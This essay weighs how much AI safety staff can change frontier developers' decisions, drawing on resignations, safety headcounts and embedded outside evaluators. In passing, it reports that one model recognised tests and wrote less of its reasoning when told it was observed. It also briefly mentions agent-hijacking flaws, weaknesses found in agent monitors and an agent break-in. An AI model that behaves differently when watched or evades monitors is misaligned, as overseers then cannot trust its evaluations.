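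Formal tests depend on staff more directly. OpenAI staff designed and ran the tests that stopped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, and without those tests the model would presumably have come out in October. Stopping the release also depended on OpenAI's leaders accepting the result, which they did in a month when the public was already alarmed. By late November the company had released a successor, Astra 6.2, so the tests delayed the product line by only weeks, though they may have improved it.

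The original Astra is a less encouraging case. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that the model recognised about half the time that researchers were testing it. When they told it that someone was reading its written reasoning, it wrote much less. The researchers told OpenAI that they couldn't say whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it in September anyway. OpenAI had held back a model that visibly misbehaved in tests, but it released one whose test results were hard to interpret. If companies generally act this way, evaluators have much more influence when they find a clear failure than when they can't tell whether a model is safe. As models get better at recognising tests, evaluators will probably find fewer clear failures, even if the models are no safer.

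The last row of the table deserves the most attention, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 50% chance that safety staff have a real influence on a company's decisions to slow down. Suppose also that after a serious break-in, the company pauses 90% of the time if staff have this influence and 70% of the time if they don't. Seeing a pause then raises the outsider's estimate to only 56%. But if the company delays a training run in a quiet month 20% of the time when staff have influence and 5% of the time when they don't, seeing such a delay raises the estimate from 50% to 80%.

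Anthropic's delay looks like the second kind. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation. Anthropic decided that its next generation of models needed a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time, so it delayed pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of text, by at least six weeks. The main aim was to improve the model's alignment and the protection of its weights. Amodei says no incident caused the delay. One commenter on the post says Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety.

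*Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the personal blog Tech Trenches, gives several reasons for doubt. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or can check the new one. The company had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in its share-sale prospectus, filed on 26 October, and it kept releasing products in the meantime. The post accepts that something in the schedule did change, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

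The dates also make public pressure a plausible cause. By 26 October Anthropic had been through seven weeks of exceptional attention to AI risk, and it was about to sell shares to the public. If that pressure had a 10% chance of producing a delay without staff influence, the outsider's probability falls from 80% to 67%. The chief executive may also simply have agreed with his staff, in which case it makes little sense to ask which of them caused the decision.

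The delay was also much shorter than some employees wanted. Mills reports that some people inside the companies think the companies should stop training new models entirely, and that several employees feel executives have lost touch with how severe the risks are. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland, writing for the group that Kokotajlo founded after leaving OpenAI, thinks many years of slowdown are necessary to make the risk very small (*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, 2026). By that standard, staff got a small part of what the problem requires, even if they deserve all the credit for the delay.

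### Leaving and staying

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that his employer and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". He had spent three years on pretraining, first at OpenAI and then for about four months at Anthropic, and had no formal power over either company's strategy. Mint's *Who is Jacob Coxon?* says that he told his bosses at Anthropic his concerns and considered a safety job there, but felt that even this would be "complicit in the race". But The Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* (2026) says that he did move to safety research, a week before he resigned. He left two months before his shares would have vested.

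Nothing public suggests that Jacob Coxon's conversations with his bosses at Anthropic changed anything. Huamani (2026) reports in *'Gambling with our lives'* that his resignation reached more than 100 million people overnight. Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with Coxon and promised a bill to pause AI development. Four days after the resignation, Amodei called for a slower pace, and Altman agreed. The speaker of the New York City Council asked Coxon to testify at an October hearing on AI safety bills, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026).

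The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credits the insider with getting three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate to support the same legislation. That probably gives him too much credit, because the Hugging Face break-in had happened less than two months earlier, more than 1,200 employees had signed *Pacing the Frontier*, and Anthropic disclosed another hacking incident in the week he resigned. Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* compares his resignation to a match thrown onto a growing pile of worrying developments. Amodei may already have been writing his essay. Public attention kept rising after the chief executives spoke, so Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #81*, attribute the surge to both the resignation and the executives' statements.

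Others who resigned with similar warnings got far less attention than Coxon. Leike and Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research, left in February 2026 and said the world was in "peril". Turner left Google DeepMind in July. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August for METR and wrote that people might not survive the race to build machines smarter than any human. Most of them knew more about safety than Coxon did. A researcher thinking of resigning publicly should therefore expect a result more like theirs than Coxon's.

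Coxon's background may have helped him get attention. If managers discount warnings from safety staff, as the LessWrong commenter argued, the public may too. A former colleague described Coxon as a "normal researcher", and he had helped build the models he had come to fear. But he had also spent three years making them more capable, and a friend had tried and failed to talk him out of working on pretraining. Anyone who takes such a job planning to resign later does the harm first and can't be sure of getting attention.

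Key staff who stayed at Anthropic made Coxon's warning more credible by endorsing it in public. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, finds this the main difference from earlier resignations. Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Marcus Williams, who monitors AI agents at OpenAI, put the risk of extinction at 70% without stronger regulation or a coordinated slowdown. Coxon says he revealed no secrets and only repeated in public what researchers say to each other. Without public support from Hubinger and the others, Anthropic could have described him as an unhappy employee who had worked there for only four months.

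Resigning drew attention that staying did not, but part of its effect depended on people who hadn't resigned. It has not yet led to a law. President Trump responded that a strong and smart president was the only guardrail the country needed, and China dismissed the American executives' worries as fearmongering. Some supporters of faster development called the resignation part of a plot to get regulation that favors the biggest companies. Coxon can still campaign, but he can no longer see what Anthropic is training.

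Staff who stay keep their inside view of the company and sometimes use it, as Carlini did when he advised against releasing Mythos. Amodei later wrote that the company probably gave up a significant part of its several-month lead by holding the model back from February to June. But staying is useful only if the person finds an opportunity like this and the company listens.

A resignation can also have effects years later. Coxon noticed when Kokotajlo and other safety researchers left OpenAI, and he met Kokotajlo before leaving Anthropic himself. Kokotajlo had by then co-written *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of how AI might develop. Jade Leung, who once led governance work at OpenAI, is now chief technology officer of the UK's AI Security Institute. Kokotajlo and Leung both used what they had learned inside OpenAI to do work they couldn't have done for a company. These results count in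 favor of leaving a company, but also of joining one first, at least for a while.

People may have some leverage before they join. When a candidate accepts a job because of one of Anthropic's safety practices, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few candidates have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He benefits from this story, and Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, points out that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may exaggerate how much the practice mattered to them. Still, a sought-after researcher can easily try this, even if she turns down every frontier developer, by telling each one which practice would have changed her mind.

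### What staff told interviewers

Resignations and open letters are unusual. Researchers have interviewed people who work on AI ethics in technology companies to find out what happens on ordinary days.

Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, interviewed 25 ethics staff at technology companies. The companies had ethics policies, but these often had little connection with what product teams did. The interviewees described three main obstacles. Their colleagues cared most about launching products, so ethical problems that might delay a launch got little attention. Managers rewarded results they could measure, and ethical improvements are hard to measure. Companies also reorganised their teams so often that ethics staff kept losing the contacts and knowledge they relied on. As a result, people who raised a problem did so at their own risk, especially if they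 came from a marginalised group.

*Where Responsible AI Meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2021) drew on interviews with 26 practitioners from 19 organisations. They often complained that their organisations acted only under outside pressure, such as from bad press or a regulator. For *It's about power* (2023), Widder, Zhen and colleagues surveyed 115 people who work on software and interviewed 21. These workers' concerns ranged from simple bugs to whether their industry should exist. Even fairly powerful engineers often couldn't resolve their concerns, because of the company's incentives or because they couldn't afford to lose their jobs.

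Later events at frontier developers fit all this quite well. Leike complained about products, OpenAI broke up his team, and most of the pauses of 2026 came after an incident. A researcher may lose more influence when an ally changes jobs or a team is broken up than when a manager openly disagrees with her. She can prepare by making friends in several teams and recording who agreed to what.

But the interviewees mostly worked on problems such as bias and privacy, often at companies whose leaders had never said that their products might kill everyone. Safety staff at Anthropic have a chief executive and senior colleagues who share their fears, so some obstacles should be smaller there, though competition makes others larger. The studies also rely on what people remembered and were willing to tell a stranger. People who had a frustrating time may be more eager to talk, and interviewers usually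 can't check their accounts with the managers who rejected their proposals. Interviews with two dozen people can show that an obstacle exists, but not how often it stops a good proposal.

### Harms that nobody hears about

Safety staff are doing far more good than the famous cases suggest if, every week, they get serious problems fixed without publicity. For example, an evaluator might discover that a new model will help people make a nerve agent if they ask in Welsh. She tells the training team, and they fix it within days. Nobody resigns or writes to a newspaper, and the company has a good reason not to publish the details.

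The famous cases can't rule this out, because outsiders see few of the decisions. Suppose safety staff at a company propose 200 changes in a year. Three refusals lead to public quarrels, and the company writes a blog post about one success. Outsiders would see the same three failures and one success whether the company adopted 20 of the changes or 150.

Failures can be invisible too. An employee who expects a refusal may never make the proposal, and a team may quietly weaken a test so that the next model passes. There is no good reason to assume that hidden successes outnumber hidden failures or matter more. A company could also adopt hundreds of minor fixes from its staff but ignore every request to delay a launch.

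Even a full list of adopted changes wouldn't show how much harm the staff had prevented. The training team might have found the Welsh problem on its own a week later, and perhaps no customer would have asked that question. To measure the effect, someone would have to record each recommendation, and what the product team intends to do without it, before the company decides, and then record what happened.

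Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to admit outside evaluators, who could keep such a record and publish the totals a year later, when most of the details would no longer be sensitive. The evaluators would need to see the recommendations as staff make them. Zvi thinks the companies haven't yet given evaluators the employee-like access they promised, partly because the companies have trade secrets to protect.

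A job applicant can do a rough version of this by asking the head of the safety team for the last five recommendations that would have delayed a launch or cost the company a lot of money, and what happened to each. If the team has never made such a recommendation, its high adoption rate is very weak evidence of influence.

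## How safety researchers are spread across organisations

An applicant should ask about a safety team's size as well as its record, since one more person usually changes less on a large team. Frontier developers don't publish the sizes of their safety teams, so she has to rely on outside estimates.

### Who counts as safety staff

The best-known estimate comes from Parmy Olson's Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (2026), which gives a total of 373 people working full time on making AI safe and trustworthy at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. That is about 3.4% of the more than 11,000 people these companies employ.

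The companies had declined to give Olson figures, so she asked Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm in London, to make its own count. The firm searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles for people who align models with human values, keep them secure, or stop them from sending users into psychosis. It counted people with vague titles such as "member of technical staff", fellows on temporary contracts, and participants in schemes that reward outsiders for reporting bugs.

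The total could therefore be wrong in either direction. It could be too high because someone who reports a bug for a reward isn't a full-time safety researcher, and someone who makes chatbots less harmful to mental health may do nothing about catastrophic risk. But a search of public profiles misses people who don't describe their work online, and a count of full-time staff leaves out an engineer who spends two days a week on safety. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all told Olson that the estimates were too low, and again declined to give their own. Anthropic said the estimate of 119 for its staff "materially understates" how many of its people work on reducing risks from advanced AI.

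*OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, in Tom's Guide, reports that the film *The AI Doc* puts the number of people focused on AI safety below 200, compared with more than 20,000 working on artificial general intelligence. The film and Chaver almost certainly use different definitions, because her estimate of about 120 people working on five security problems would be more than half of the film's total.

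A small team can also achieve a lot. Olson points out that about a dozen of DeepMind's roughly 4,000 people did most of the protein-folding work that won its chief executive a Nobel prize.

Her column leaves out everyone who works on safety elsewhere:

- government bodies, such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI)
- independent evaluators, such as METR and Apollo Research
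- research nonprofits, such as Redwood Research
- universities

A researcher considering a particular job needs a much narrower count than any of these. Suppose a company has 119 safety staff, but only three of them build monitors for AI agents. If she joins to build monitors, she will be the 120th member of the safety staff but only the fourth person working on her task. She should also count people at other organisations whose monitors the company might use.

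### What one more person adds

A made-up model illustrates how much team size could matter. Suppose a team of *n* people produces a benefit of ln(1 + *n*), where ln is the natural logarithm. Each new person adds some benefit, but less than the person before, because the first few people take the most useful tasks. A newcomer to a team of *n* adds ln((*n* + 2)/(*n* + 1)).

| People already on the team | Benefit the newcomer adds | Compared with the 301st person |
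|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 209 times |
| 10 | 0.087 | 26 times |
| 119 | 0.0083 | 2.5 times |
| 300 | 0.0033 | the same |

The eleventh person on a safety team adds about 26 times as much as the 301st. The dispute over Anthropic's headcount matters especially to applicants, because if the company has 300 safety staff, a new hire would add only 40% as much as on a team of 119.

For some tasks, though, a team below a certain size achieves very little. Suppose a company wants people to watch its monitor's alerts at all hours. A week has 168 hours, so four people working forty hours each leave eight uncovered. If a thief or a misaligned agent can find that gap, the four may provide hardly any protection, and the fifth person provides most of the benefit. The second person to join achieves little unless three more follow, so she should find out whether the company has budgeted for them.

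Colleagues can also make one another more productive. Some people who have worked at frontier companies say they get expert help there much faster than elsewhere. If each newcomer can help everyone already there, the benefit might grow with the square of the team's size. The eleventh person would then add 121 − 100 = 21 units, and the 301st would add 90,601 − 90,000 = 601, about 29 times as much. This reverses the conclusion from the logarithm.

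Real teams probably follow the square at first and the logarithm later, since nobody can work closely with 300 people. An applicant can find out roughly which stage a team has reached by asking its manager what the team would do with one more person. If the manager names an important task that has gone undone for six months for lack of staff, the applicant would probably add a lot. If the manager says the team can always use good people, the applicant should be more doubtful.

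### Concentration at Anthropic

By Glass.ai's figures, Anthropic employs almost a third of the safety staff at the four companies. Shlegeris made an exception for Anthropic in his advice against quitting because, he said, many people there will already try to put reasonable safeguards in place, so one more person adds much less to that effort. But he thought it might still make sense to work there, especially for someone who sees it as a good place to do safety research that other companies can use.

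We can use the logarithm to roughly estimate the size of this exception. Suppose four companies pose equal risk, and the 120th person at Anthropic does research that all four can use. That person adds 4 × 0.0083 = 0.033, while an eleventh person at a small team who only installs safeguards at their own company adds 0.087. The small team is still the better choice if every company adopts the same share of the work, but Anthropic becomes better if the small team's company adopts less than about 38% as much as the others.

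Carlsmith took the objection about concentration seriously before he joined. He listed several harms it might cause:

- Researchers in one place may come to think alike.
- People may become less willing to criticise Anthropic in public.
- Working there may become a mark of status in ways that harm the field.
- Some of the researchers might do more good elsewhere.
- The field may depend too much on what happens to one company.

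Some of these harms reach people outside Anthropic. A university researcher who hopes to work there has a reason to soften a paper that criticises the company. In 2026 the US government labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk and later prompted it to shut off two models, which makes the risk of depending on one company look less theoretical. Neither step is known to have stopped its safety research, but a harsher order could interrupt the work of more than a hundred safety staff at once.

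Carlsmith joined Anthropic despite the concern about concentrating safety researchers there. He thought it was a notably better place for him to do the work he wanted to do on the model specification, and he saw some benefits in having many colleagues with similar concerns. Beyond that, he said he was "mostly just biting the bullet" on adding to the concentration. His choice is easier to defend if one counts the people working on his task rather than all the safety researchers at the company, because that group was small. Olson describes Claude's constitution as mainly the work of one person, and Anthropic names two lead authors.

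He also notes that the concentration of talent affects how to judge Anthropic as a whole. He feels worse about a world without Anthropic than about the present one, but he warns that anyone imagining that world has to ask what Anthropic's current staff would be doing in it. Some might be running safety teams at its competitors or testing models for a government.

However, an applicant who turns down a post may not reduce the concentration, because another safety researcher may take it and leave the team the same size. The concentration falls only if the post stays empty or goes to someone who wasn't working on safety before. Governments and donors can do more than an applicant can, by creating posts elsewhere that safety researchers would prefer.

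### Working for a government, an evaluator or a university

Money is an obstacle. In 2025 a reader of Carlsmith's announcement estimated that Anthropic offered mid-level engineers and researchers about $550,000 a year. If a nonprofit offers a researcher $200,000, she could take the company job and donate the $350,000 difference, less tax, which might pay for another researcher at the nonprofit.

That plan works only if the nonprofit is short of money. METR's *Updates* page reports that the group raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026. If an employee costs $500,000 a year, including computing and office space, the commitments would pay for about 142 years of one employee's work. A donation from our researcher would add little, so METR probably needs her skills more than her money. A smaller organisation without such donors might prefer the money.

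Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that external evaluators often get little time and limited access to models and information. This can make their tests less rigorous and their conclusions less certain.

Government researchers have still found serious flaws. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer. CAISI had early access to the system and attacked it again after release. Its staff found two new security flaws, which they first thought OpenAI's other defences made unusable. They then combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking AI agents. This attack worked about half the time and could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites.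 UK researchers worked with OpenAI on safeguards against biological misuse.

These arrangements were voluntary, so a company that dislikes a government institute's findings could offer less access next time, unless a law requires it to cooperate.

METR's work shows that a few outsiders can add a lot to a large internal team. In March 2026 one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own agents and found several new weaknesses. In October METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood had done the same at OpenAI, with similar results. A researcher who wants to improve monitors could therefore test them for METR instead of building them for a developer. She would also learn about the mistakes of more than one company. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk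 Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

METR says on its *Featured Research* page that it accepts no payment for this work, although companies provide access and tokens, the units in which they measure and charge for model use. METR is therefore more financially independent than an employee with shares, but it can't publish whatever it likes. In its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) disclosed that it had worked under a non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post. Readers can't tell what the evaluators would have written without that review.

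Policy jobs offer less access to models, but they let people do work that companies wouldn't pay for. Wiblin's *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* examines a leaked federal bill that Anthropic had drafted. Under the draft, the government could halt a model's training only if the Commerce Secretary personally approved a detailed case and a federal court in Washington agreed. Each order would expire after 45 days. An Anthropic employee could object to these terms internally, but someone at a think tank can publish a line-by-line criticism without asking permission. Wiblin thinks such criticism has achieved a lot with modest effort, partly because companies fear that their staff will decide they are working for the bad guys.

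Law enforcement also needs technical people. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. Someone has to explain to a court what the agents did and whether better safeguards would have stopped them, and OpenAI's employees can't easily do that for the state.

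Universities suit research that doesn't need a company's strongest models, such as theoretical work on why a system might pursue the wrong aims. A doctoral student usually has more freedom to follow an unpromising idea than an employee whose manager wants results for the next release. However, someone who expects superintelligence in two years has little reason to start a four-year degree.

### Outside evaluators with inside access

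In September 2026 Anthropic promised to admit independent evaluators with an employee's access, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

Anthropic has come closer to keeping its promise. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees now have desks and computers at Anthropic, and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto what they publish about risks, incidents and its practices, but it can require narrowly defined deletions. METR can object to these in public without revealing what was deleted. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic encourages staff to share information with the six as they would with a colleague working on alignment risk.

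OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Their terms are much narrower:

| Evaluator and company | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in a risk report | Needs approval to publish |
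| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers | Four months, with agreed models and questions |
| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality and coverage of alignment tests | Six weeks, with no public results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

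Apollo's contract with OpenAI combines limits on access with limits on publication. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) reports that Apollo's researchers can talk only to employees whom OpenAI has approved. If they learn something important from these employees, they can publish it only if they establish it independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes Apollo's explanation that it can tell readers when OpenAI has refused to confirm something. OpenAI also agreed not to withhold a finding just because it is unfavorable. These protections are useful, but they don't help with a problem that no approved employee mentions.

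Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, as saying that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. This is a serious gap because employees use Slack to tell each other what is going wrong. OpenAI replies that no standards yet exist for this kind of evaluation, that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Zvi adds that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules.

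Anthropic's arrangement with METR is the best evidence so far that a job can combine an employee's access with an outsider's freedom. It doesn't fully replace an employee's job, since the six can't change how Anthropic trains its models. It also depends on Anthropic's goodwill. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but concedes that the parallel is imperfect. Unlike a bank, Anthropic chose who would examine it, and it could decide not to invite METR back unless a law required it to.

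Payment can weaken independence further. Clubic reports that Anthropic requires its evaluators, among other things, to own no shares in the company and not to depend on it for money. But Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture, the first embedded evaluator it named, and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has published an open letter opposing such arrangements. A researcher offered one of these jobs should ask who pays her employer, what else it sells to the developer, and who decides whether she can publish.

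There are also very few of these posts. METR has six people at Anthropic, and Apollo is putting together a team of six for OpenAI. If the logarithm applied here too, a seventh evaluator at Anthropic would add 16 times as much as a 120th member of its safety staff. The comparison is only rough because an evaluator reports problems while an employee can fix them. But a researcher whose main aim is to give the public evidence of danger should probably apply to METR before Anthropic.

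### When everyone follows the same advice

One person's choice of company doesn't affect how the field is spread, but the choices of hundreds of people who reason the same way do. Someone who accepts the argument from general presence will tend to choose a company that welcomes people worried about AI safety, pays well and has colleagues she likes. Her joining makes that company slightly more attractive to the next worried person, so the most welcoming company fills up first and the least careful one gets whoever is left.

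Suppose 296 safety researchers choose among four companies that pose equal risk. The companies adopt 40%, 10%, 8% and 2% of their safety staff's work. Each team's benefit is the share of its work that the company adopts, multiplied by the logarithm of one plus the team's size.

| How the researchers choose | Team sizes | Total benefit, compared with the best possible |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone joins the most willing company | 296, 0, 0, 0 | 80% |
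| Equal teams | 74, 74, 74, 74 | 91% |
| In proportion to adoption | 199, 49, 39, 9 | 100% |

In the best arrangement, the ratio of the share of work adopted to one plus the team's size is the same everywhere. For example, a team of 199 with 40% of its work adopted and a team of 9 with 2% adopted both have a ratio of 0.2%. If the ratio were higher at one company, moving a researcher there would increase the total.

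In this example, two thirds of the researchers should work for the company most willing to use their work, so concentrating researchers at one company isn't necessarily a mistake. But the company that ignores 98% of its safety staff's work should still have nine researchers, or about 35 if it posed four times as much risk as each of the others.

A researcher can use the same ratio to decide where to work, but she should apply it to where people work now, not where they would ideally work. The advice changes once enough people have followed it.

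The argument from a specific threat partly limits overcrowding, because if ten people are already building a monitor, the eleventh can see that she is less needed. The argument from general presence involves no task that others could finish. In principle, it implies that researchers should join the company with the fewest employees worried about safety, since they would change the workforce most there. But that company may not want to hire them, and they may not want to work there.

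Departures can make the imbalance worse. Lazzaro (2024) suggested that growing distrust of Altman and OpenAI might be helping competitors such as Anthropic attract researchers. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic*, described a one-sided contest for talent. Both articles concern AI researchers and engineers in general, but safety staff have moved in the same direction. If a safety researcher leaves a team of twenty to join Anthropic's team of 119, her old team loses about six times as much as her new one gains, on the logarithmic assumption. The move reduces risk overall only if Anthropic adopts more than six times as large a share of her work as her old employer did, which is possible if that employer ignored nearly all of it.

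Each departure also affects the people who stay. In a team of ten, for example, one person might stay even if she were alone, another might need at least one colleague, another two, and so on up to a person who needs nine. With all ten present, everyone has nine colleagues and nobody wants to leave. If the person who needs nine leaves, the others still have enough colleagues to stay. But if the person who would have stayed alone moves abroad, everyone else has only eight colleagues. The one who needs nine quits, then the one who needs eight, and so on until nobody is left.

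Real people also care about pay, projects and managers, so a whole team rarely disappears in exactly this way. Still, the example suggests that someone willing to stay with very few allies may contribute much more to a reluctant company's team by staying than through her own research. It also suggests that people who want to join such a company should try to join at the same time, so that they have allies from the start.

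Outside evaluators also depend on safety staff inside the companies. In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI fired three employees who worked on safety, ostensibly for improperly sharing information during an outside collaboration. Boise State Public Radio reports that one of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the two outside groups that investigated the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI may have had good grounds that it hasn't made public. Even so, outside evaluators need someone at the company to explain which records exist and which matter. If the employees who know this are gone or afraid to talk, adding more outside evaluators won't replace them.
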